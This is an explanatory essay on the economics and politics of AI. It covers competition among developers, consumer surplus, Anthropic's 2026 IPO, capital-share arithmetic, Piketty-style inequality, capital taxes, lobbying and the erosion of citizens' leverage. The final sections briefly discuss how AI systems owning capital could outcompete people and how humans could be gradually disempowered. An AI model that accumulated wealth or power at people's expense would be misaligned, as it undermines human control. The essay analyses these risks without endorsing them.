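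Companies also seem willing to pay for quality. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the tasks businesses gave Claude through its programming interface, the most common tended to cost more than the rarer ones. It concluded that price had only a weak influence on what businesses used the model for. The data don't show what those businesses would do if a rival offered the same quality for less.

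Korinek and Vipra worry about two further advantages. A technology company that owns a large social network or video site can train models on data that rivals can't get. And a developer with the best model can use it to speed up its own research, which might widen its lead until nobody can catch up. Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that this will make one company dominant. Developers' models have stayed close in quality so far, but AI is doing a growing share of their research, so the past is a limited guide to whether they will stay close.

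### What users keep

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, so it doesn't appear in a company's accounts. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by asking Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $98. Multiplying this by about 82 million adult users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. The main providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so users kept around 93% of the surplus and revenue combined. Nordhaus estimated that consumers kept an even higher share of the value from innovation in general.

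The figure is useful only as a rough guide. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can raise the average. Someone who would struggle without any AI might hardly notice losing one chatbot, so the total is a poor measure of what each provider contributes. The survey also can't subtract AI's harms to a user, such as a lower wage.

Investors also paid for part of this surplus. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money in 2024, much like the developer in the table that charges $0.05 and loses $10 billion. Users will keep less of the surplus if those companies later raise prices to recover their losses, though competition or lower running costs could prevent such increases.

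### Who owns the AI companies

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The offer price was $83 a share. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which still implies a value above $1.7 trillion.

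The public paid $81.3 billion for roughly a twentieth of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that up to 20% of the offered shares, or about 1% of the company, were for individual investors. Founders, employees, investment funds and large companies such as Amazon and Google had bought or received most of the rest of the company when Anthropic was worth far less.

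Employees are among the biggest winners. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and they could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If employees together held just 5% of the company, their stakes would average about $16 million each at that day's closing price. Shares like these make these workers much richer than their salaries do.

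Ordinary savers will own some Anthropic stock as index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies, add it. Revell (2026) noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that these could soon include the funds in Americans' workplace pension plans. But if Anthropic makes up 2% of such a fund, a bus driver with $50,000 in it owns only $1,000 of Anthropic. Many people have no fund at all. The richest tenth of American households own around 90% of the shares that households hold, while the poorer half own about 1%.

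Control is even more concentrated than ownership. Nolan reports that a special class of shares gives Anthropic's seven founders firm control, so a pension fund can receive part of the profits and still have almost no say.

OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, is still a private company. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. These stakes have since shrunk because OpenAI issued new shares. The foundation's stake means that part of any profit should go to charitable work, which its directors choose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2027.

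### Which countries gain

Countries can gain from AI by using it or by owning the companies that sell it. Appel and colleagues measured use in a million conversations with Claude from August 2025. They divided each country's share of the conversations by its share of the world's working-age people. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, people in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as people in Nigeria.

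Richer countries generally scored higher. Appel and colleagues warn that if the countries that use AI most also gain the most productivity, AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up. But their data cover only one company's chatbot, and people in poorer countries may prefer free rivals. Greater use also doesn't necessarily mean greater benefit, since a nurse in a village without a doctor may gain more from one good answer than a consultant in Singapore gains from fifty.

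Countries probably differ more in how much of the AI industry they own than in how much they use AI. The companies that design the chips, run the largest clouds and develop the leading closed models are mostly American. If a Kenyan company pays $10,000 for an American AI service that saves it $30,000, Kenya is $20,000 better off and the American suppliers share the $10,000. Both countries gain, but taxes on the profits go mostly to the United States. The result is worse for a country that used to sell the work AI now does. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank's customers may pay less, but the Philippines loses wages it earned from abroad.

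Open-weight models let countries without a leading developer avoid part of this payment, because local companies can run and adapt the models themselves. Those companies still have to buy or rent chips, so they save much more on the model than on computing.

### Transistor or platform?

The gains from the transistor spread because rivals could get the technology and reach customers with it. Both conditions hold for most new AI applications. A small company can rent an excellent model today, much as Sony could license the transistor, and competition among such companies should pass most of the gains to customers. Office software is the main exception, because Microsoft and Google already have the customers and can put their own AI in front of them.

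In late 2026, AI models were still closer to the transistor than to a dominant platform. Open weights give other companies access to the technology, much as Bell's licences did, but Bell was bound by its licences, while no contract obliges Moonshot or Amazon to release its next model. Developers' move into agents and digital workers would make them more like dominant platforms, whose rivals can fail to win customers even with equally good technology. Rules that let customers take their data and an agent's accumulated memory to another supplier would make this less likely, and are much easier to introduce before companies depend on one supplier.

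Cloud computing already looks like a platform business, with a few large providers, high profits and customers who find it costly to leave. Nvidia's position is closer to Bell's before 1952, since one company controls a technology that the whole industry needs. Nvidia's largest customers have the money and the motive to design their own chips, which may eventually lower prices, but they would still need TSMC to make most of them.

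Neither comparison suits energy and land. A regulated electricity company can't charge whatever it likes, while the owner of a field beside a power line can sell to the highest bidder. Building more power stations and lines would reduce the rents on existing ones, but the supply of land next to a city is fixed. Even if competition drove the price of AI down to its running cost, the owners of such land could keep part of the gain without having built a model, a chip or a data centre.

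## What changes if machines can replace nearly all labour

Competition among AI companies helps people as customers, but most people depend on wages to buy things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep earning wages for decades, moving to new tasks as machines take over old ones. If machines could do nearly all the new tasks too, cheap AI would do little to help people who had no wages to spend on it. People disagree about whether this could happen soon, but its effect on incomes is a separate question that arithmetic can partly answer.

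### Who sets the pace of adoption

Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks they drew their evidence of slow adoption from the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace. In his scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Even in medicine, 76% of doctors in a study he cites had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide on its use.

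Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things, and both are too old to describe 2026.

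Alexander's point is strongest where newcomers can take customers from cautious firms. A two-person company that does bookkeeping with AI can undercut an old accountancy practice, so the industry can change before most of its existing firms do. This is harder with hospitals, because a newcomer needs a licence to compete.

He also doubts that the real world imposes fixed speed limits on AI. Self-driving cars took two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the obstacle was how little the software learned from each mile, which could improve. This argument is good for driving but weaker for medicine, since even a cleverer researcher would have to wait years for clinical trial results.

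Other critics object to the comparison with electricity because AI agents increasingly decide what to do next, which electricity never did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to stay ahead of AI alone, but that did not last in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person and a computer together could beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because raw calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage there that it wouldn't have in, say, forecasting elections.

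### What events have overtaken

In the joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps expected, among other things, that AI systems in early 2029 would not be able to discover new science independently, but that expectation lasted less than a year.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its internal model had shown that a solution can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force (Guillen 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

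Neither camp made an exception for mathematics, which weakens the defence that mathematics isn't an experimental science. Alpöge's part may mean that Claude didn't work independently, but the Navier–Stokes result came from OpenAI's model. Narayanan's assessment became outdated even faster. In July 2026, he wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human discoveries, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics.

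The joint statement also predicted that, before strong AGI, AI systems wouldn't be able to work alone for long periods. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues had accepted by May 2026, in a follow-up to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that agents could make progress on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The *AI 2027* camp changed its forecasts too. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028.

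In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses AI sceptics of playing a "shell game" in which they ask to be woken when AI does some dramatic thing, then pick a harder thing once it has. The charge doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already said that breakthroughs don't count against their view. But some other kind of evidence must then be able to count against it.

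### Why capability alone doesn't settle it

Narayanan's best example is software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would get only 50% more done in the same time. Narayanan thinks the remaining parts are growing.

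Other obstacles to adoption are unrelated to what a technology can do. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment exists and the costs of delaying the upgrade are well known.

Mathematics has very few of these obstacles. A proof needs no customers, patients or licence, and a computer can check it. The speed of change there fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that obstacles outside the laboratory set the pace, and shows how fast a field can change without them. After OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in October 2026, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Thompson (2026) reports this grief in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* but still doubts that AI will wipe out hundreds of millions of jobs within five years. Universities pay most mathematicians partly to teach, so even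 Duminil-Copin's colleagues may keep their salaries for some time.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the relevant evidence is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They object that a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months stops there. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Under the broader test in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), AI is continuous with earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and a break is more likely if AI overwhelms these institutions within months.

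The best evidence about incomes would be what happens to people after a machine takes over their tasks. If they usually find other work at similar pay, machines are not yet good substitutes for labour in general. If firms in many industries cut staff within a year or two of a new capability, and machines have also taken the jobs those people apply for, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. That hasn't happened so far. Unemployment in America was below 5% in the spring of 2026, and the gap in young people's hiring has come without widespread job losses. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

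Narayanan and Kapoor haven't changed their central claim since the proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities does. They are also founding a research organisation to collect evidence on diffusion and self-improving AI.

### How substitution changes the shares

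The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital, firms use about *s*% more capital per worker. Conversely, when capital per worker grows by 1%, wages rise by about (1/*s*)% relative to what each unit of capital earns.

Call the amount of capital *K*, the amount of labour *L*, the income from each unit of capital *r* and the wage *w*. Capital's share of income divided by labour's share is *rK/wL*, which is the same as (*K/L*) divided by (*w/r*). If *s* stays constant, *w/r* is proportional to (*K/L*) to the power 1/*s*. Dividing one by the other gives

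capital share ÷ labour share ∝ (*K/L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*)

The exponent is negative when *s* is below 1 and positive when *s* is above 1. Suppose owners start with 40% of income and workers with 60%, a ratio of 0.67. If capital per worker grows tenfold and *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital's share to about 6%. If *s* is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68%.

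| Capital per worker | Capital share if *s* = 0.5 | if *s* = 1 | if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.07% | 40% | 95% |

Most estimates for past economies put *s* below 1. Capital per worker has grown enormously since 1800, yet capital's share never collapsed as the second column suggests it should. The usual explanation is that better technology also let each worker make good use of more machines, so labour did not become as scarce relative to capital as the growth in capital per worker would imply.

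### When wages rise and when they fall

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers get 60, and capital grows tenfold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. If *s* is 0.5, income rises to 156 and workers get 146 of it, so wages rise by 144%. If *s* is 2, income rises to 348 and workers get 112, so wages rise by 86%. Wages rise in both cases because extra machines still make each hour of human work more valuable.

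Owners' income, by contrast, falls from 40 to 10 if *s* is 0.5 and rises to 236 if *s* is 2. Workers therefore gain more when machines are bad at replacing them, even though the country as a whole gains much less.

This calculation assumes more machines, but not machines that are better at human work. Automation changes what machines can do, and that can lower wages. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share, so if automation halves the share from 60% to 30%, output per worker has to double to keep the average wage the same. This is how the clerks lost out when a slightly better machine took over their tasks.

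Wages fall furthest when machines become perfect substitutes for workers. If a robot that costs $8 an hour can do everything a warehouse worker does, an employer who wants to save money won't pay the worker more than $8. If the robot's cost drops to $3, the most the worker can ask for also drops to $3.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if machines are better at every task, there are only so many machines, so it is most profitable to use them where their advantage over people is largest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it only means that people could find work at some wage, which might not cover food and rent.

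### Why the rich might end up owning almost everything

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow for generations unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Most economists disagreed. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

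Trammell and Patel's argument begins with the substitution of machines for workers. In the past, a rich family that kept buying hammers soon ran short of workers to use them, so each new hammer earned less and wages rose, which held inequality back. Once robots can swing the hammers, this no longer happens, and *s* rises above 1. Trammell and Patel don't claim to know when that will be. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gives a median date just after 2100 for machines that can fully automate all human work, with a 25% chance by 2058. The survey predates the proofs of 2026, so its respondents might well give earlier dates now.

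People would enter this world with very unequal amounts of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 0.75, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help build robots or run data centres.

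The gap then widens if the rich save more or earn higher returns, as they have in the past. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 6% a year and the other by 4%. The first is nearly seven times as large as the second after a century, and 45 times as large after two.

Small investors may earn lower returns partly because they often can't buy shares in the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The public could only buy shares in Anthropic, for example, once it was worth about $1.5 trillion. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings or value obscure companies, but Trammell and Patel doubt the gap will close.

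Today a young person without rich parents can save from wages, and a new founder can overtake an old family. If machines do the work and start the companies, neither will be possible. Family fortunes would still disappear when an heir squandered them, but Trammell and Patel expect more families to guard against this with trusts that limit what heirs can spend. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced labour, or to their descendants, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run.

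The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by giving their workers better equipment. If labour no longer matters, a country's income depends mostly on the capital it already has. Oil and minerals would make little difference, since natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

This whole argument is about relative wealth. Trammell and Patel say that people might still work in such a world and that wages might even be very high. Someone who measures gains only in absolute terms could accept every step of the argument and still see little to object to in the outcome.

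### Can labour's share really fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share would rise if machines could easily replace workers, but doubts that it would reach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that a 100% share would require an extreme condition, either that machines replace people perfectly at everything or that capital keeps growing for ever.

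Capital keeps growing only while investing is worthwhile. Investors want perhaps 3% a year for their patience, and they also have to cover the falling value of their machines. Albrecht thinks AI raises this second cost, because the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year, it has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying.

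Suppose *s* is 2 in the formula and new machines earn 50% a year at first. As capital grows, their earnings fall towards 20% but never below it. With a hurdle of 33%, investors stop adding machines when capital per worker has grown about fivefold, and capital's share settles at roughly 61%. If machines lost only 10% of their value a year, the hurdle would be 13%. Earnings would never fall that low, so capital would grow without end and labour's share would shrink towards zero. These numbers are made up, but they show that how fast hardware loses value could matter as much as how clever the AI is.

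In 2025, Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, modelled an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He separates work that is essential for growth from work that is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the essential work but may leave some of the rest to people. Wages settle at what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere.

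If replacing a nurse takes computing that could earn $40,000 a year in some other use, her pay tends towards $40,000. It then stops growing, because in this model extra computing raises output in proportion and no longer makes her work more valuable. If the economy grows a hundredfold while wages stay the same, labour's share of income falls to almost nothing, even if nobody's pay is cut. But a nurse would lose pay if the computing needed to replace her were worth less than she earns now. Restrepo also assumes that computing power keeps expanding, while Albrecht thinks investors might stop paying for that expansion.

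### Who would own the machines?

In *Dos Capital* (2026), Mowshowitz challenges a different part of the argument. He agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and even calls it basic math, but he thinks Trammell and Patel also tacitly assume that people survive, keep control of AI systems smarter than they are, and still own nearly all capital. If AI systems are allowed to own property, and they invest better than people do, the same compounding that favours rich families over poor ones would favour AI systems over both.

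He also finds it odd to expect today's property rights to last until somebody owns a galaxy. Governments have often seized property after much smaller changes. Trammell and Patel describe their essay as working out what follows from Piketty's model, so it's a little unfair to fault them for leaving out what else might change. But anyone who uses their conclusion as a forecast also has to accept its unstated premises.

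Mowshowitz then asks why inequality on that scale would be bad. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while someone else owned galaxies, provided that political life stayed stable. He takes seriously the objection that enough wealth soon becomes power. He also insists that markets alone wouldn't be enough, because people with no capital and no useful labour would starve however low prices fell.

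### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because owners can otherwise build their next factory elsewhere. An investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs around a decade at a 5% return to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one, while one year is enough at a 100% return.

Rich countries can bully small tax havens today. The United States made Switzerland abandon its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to its banks. In an automated world, a haven that attracted enough robot factories could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

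Albrecht has a further objection, which applies even to a worldwide tax. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half of all income from capital. Machines then have to earn 10% before tax, so firms use fewer of them. The remaining workers have less equipment, so they produce and earn less. If savers never accept less than 5%, workers lose in the long run even if they receive all the tax revenue, because output falls while the savers' rate of return does not. The owners' total income also falls, so the tax can reduce inequality while making workers poorer.

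A very high tax on all capital makes more sense in the world Trammell and Patel describe than in one where AI stays ordinary and most people live on their pay. Workers could gain from the tax if rich people would keep saving for a lower return, and once wages are close to zero, the tax can't lower them much further.

Taxes on land avoid this problem, since landowners can't make less land or move it abroad, and they make sense whether or not machines replace nearly all labour. Trammell and Patel object that taxing land and other natural resources would raise too little to equalise incomes, because the tax can't take more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of output. But if output grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of everything the country produces today. That would keep everyone out of poverty but barely reduce the largest fortunes, so whether it's enough depends on whether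 the goal is to guarantee a minimum income or to limit inequality.

Inheritance taxes also suit both cases. Trammell and Patel note that around half of bequests is money people would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it discourages saving less than other capital taxes do. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich might not die in an automated future, in which case inheritance taxes would work better if AI remains an ordinary technology than in the automated future they were proposed for.

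Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum rate of spending, to stop the thriftiest families' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Mowshowitz expects this to cause enormous waste, and it's hard to see why anyone would want it while wages still matter. Trammell and Patel's idea of helping small savers pool their money to invest in private companies makes more sense now, although such companies are risky and a saver with $2,000 can't afford to lose it.

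### Compute budgets and public funds

The value of Altman's "compute budget" for everyone on Earth would depend on whether each person received a fixed amount of computing or a fixed fraction of the world's total. A fixed amount gets cheaper as chips improve, so a grant worth $1,000 today might sell for $100 in a few years. People could still use it to answer as many questions, but selling it would cover less rent. A fixed fraction, which people could use or rent out, would hold its value much better. If computers did most of the work, it would be a share in the main source of income.

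While AI remains an ordinary technology, a compute budget is less useful. Many people already get good AI for free, and someone who can't pay for a dentist would rather have the cash. A compute budget might still help students or small firms in poor countries that can't afford the best models.

A public wealth fund spreads ownership more widely. The government buys shares in many companies on behalf of its citizens and pays them some of the returns. Norway saves its oil revenue in such a fund, and Alaska's has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Suppose a fund owns a fifth of a country's capital and pays out everything it earns. If 40% of national income goes to owners of capital, citizens receive 8% of national income through the fund. If capital's share rises to 95%, they receive 19% without a new law.

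This makes a fund a kind of insurance against losing one's wage, and a modest one is reasonable even for a government that agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI stays ordinary, the fund earns ordinary returns, though it can lose money like any other investor. A bigger difficulty is how the fund acquires its shares. If it buys them at the market price, that price already includes the profits investors expect, so the fund gains only if AI does better than that. If the government makes companies hand over shares for nothing, this is effectively a tax on capital and has the same effect on investment.

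Buying early helps only if investors underestimate AI. A government that starts a fund after machines have replaced most workers would have little income from wage taxes to pay for it, and would have to buy at prices that already reflect the change.

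## How concentrated wealth becomes power

The owner of an AI company, or of a field beside a power line, gets an income from it and may also get the power to shape what other people are allowed to do. Growth can raise everyone's income, but it can't give everyone a larger say. Suppose the ten people in the earlier economy settle their disputes by vote, with one vote each. If the owner gains enough influence to decide half the disputes alone, the nine workers have a say in only the other half, however rich all ten become.

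Economic growth can protect people from some kinds of power. A worker with six months' savings, for example, can leave a bullying employer. But one person's say over shared rules, such as taxes or the limits on AI companies, can grow only if someone else's shrinks.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies are spending more to influence American politicians. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

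These sums are tiny for such companies. Anthropic spent about two cents of every hundred dollars of its revenue on lobbying. Influence may be cheap, but the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and his colleagues argued in 2003 that low spending is evidence against the idea that money buys laws, because companies would spend far more if a few million dollars reliably bought a law worth billions.

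Campaign donors seem to get more access to senior congressional officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. A meeting doesn't guarantee a politician's vote, but people who never get one have less chance to change the politician's mind.

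AI companies and their owners spent much more on the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few executives and investors. That is about a twentieth of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on Senate and House races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups, across all industries, gave at least $1.03 billion.

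*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. AI companies therefore funded opposing sides, but ordinary voters had no comparable sum to spend on either.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the 2026 midterms lost, as did the groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that a backlash in both parties had made the groups change tactics even before the vote. However, Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who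 supported them. Election results also don't capture cases where a lawmaker quietly drops an AI bill to avoid a $10 million advertising campaign. Money probably has more effect on obscure clauses than on subjects that voters care about, and by late 2026 many voters cared about AI.

### Owning what others depend on

Rich people can also buy the newspapers and social media platforms where others argue about politics. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and merged it with his AI company, xAI, in 2025. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns *The Washington Post*, and in 2025 he told its opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) argues that the wealthy, whatever their intentions, outbid ordinary people for influence over media and politicians.

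The best evidence on whether this changes votes comes from television. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News by 2000 with towns where they hadn't. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An effect that small matters only in close elections, such as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

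Infrastructure gives its owners more direct power. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, so a private citizen affected how a country fought a war. In June 2025, after President Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a quarrel, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours.

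A government is in a stronger position with an AI company when it can buy from another. In early 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Competition among AI developers kept the government from depending on one company, but it also made it harder for any company to insist on limits to how the government used AI. Whether that is good depends on whether one trusts the government or the companies more.

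A government that uses little AI can also lose control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if public agencies adopt AI too slowly, private companies may take over basic government functions with less accountability. People already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the official rules are complicated. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer, the user can't appeal it as they could an official's decision.

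AI companies also depend on others for land, power lines and local permits, which gives their neighbours some leverage. Opposition to data centres has become a major theme in American politics and crosses party lines. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that this debate distracts people from the companies' wider political and financial influence. But a county that can refuse a data centre has at least one way to bargain with these companies.

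### Does policy follow the preferences of the rich?

In a 2014 study of who influences American federal policy, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. It made about 18% of the changes that only one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. The opinions of middle-income people made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and for organised interest groups.

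Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir showed that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, partly because it is hard to separate the effects of two groups whose opinions rise and fall together.

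Gilens and Page call it "democracy by coincidence" when people get what they want only because the affluent also want it. AI might end that coincidence. A middle-income person and a founder can both want economic growth while wages rise with it, but they may disagree sharply about taxes on capital if wages stop rising.

The study's "affluent" people were at the 90th percentile of income, closer to a successful dentist than to a billionaire, so it provides little evidence about the owners of AI companies. Its data are also American and more than twenty years old. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found a similar bias towards the better off in Germany, where private money matters much less in campaigns, so limiting donations might not remove the bias. Politicians who are well off may simply share the views of other well-off people.

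The evidence supports the claim that richer people have more influence, but not the claim that everyone else has none.

### When rulers no longer need people

Workers and soldiers have political influence partly because they can refuse to work or fight. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where the plotters' opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days. If machines had done the soldiers' job, the plotters would not have needed the soldiers' consent.

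The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson based a theory of democracy on this kind of leverage. When the poor threaten a revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but they can break the promise once the threat passes. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can enforce it later. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain extended the vote in 1832 and 1867, when its rulers feared unrest.

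Suppose democracy would cost a country's owners 20 in higher taxes. Ignoring a general strike would cost them 50 in lost output, and suppressing it would cost 30 because soldiers want pay and some desert, so sharing power is the cheapest choice. If machines do nearly all the work, a strike might cost only 5, and the owners can ignore it. Machines that can suppress protests would also weaken the owners' reason to share power, even if the factories still needed people.

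Acemoglu and Robinson's theory doesn't explain every case. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found that conflict over distribution drove only a little more than half of them. Foreign pressure and splits within the elite explain many others. Citizens of today's democracies also already have the vote and only need to keep it, although the theory also predicts that elites will sometimes overthrow a democracy that costs them too much.

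*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies a related idea, the "resource curse", to AI. Some oil-rich governments neglect their people because oil revenue funds the state. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of federal revenue. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people if AI systems produced most income, and they want to spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before that happens.

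Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Even if they're right, oil never removed the need for teachers, soldiers and clerks, so its history is a weak test of what Drago and Laine fear.

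*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function, and that this dependence weakens as AI replaces human workers, officials and writers. The effects also reinforce one another. Companies that earn money with few workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws can help them replace more people. None of this requires anyone to plan a coup or any AI system to disobey. Eventually, people might be unable to change course even if nearly all of them wanted to.

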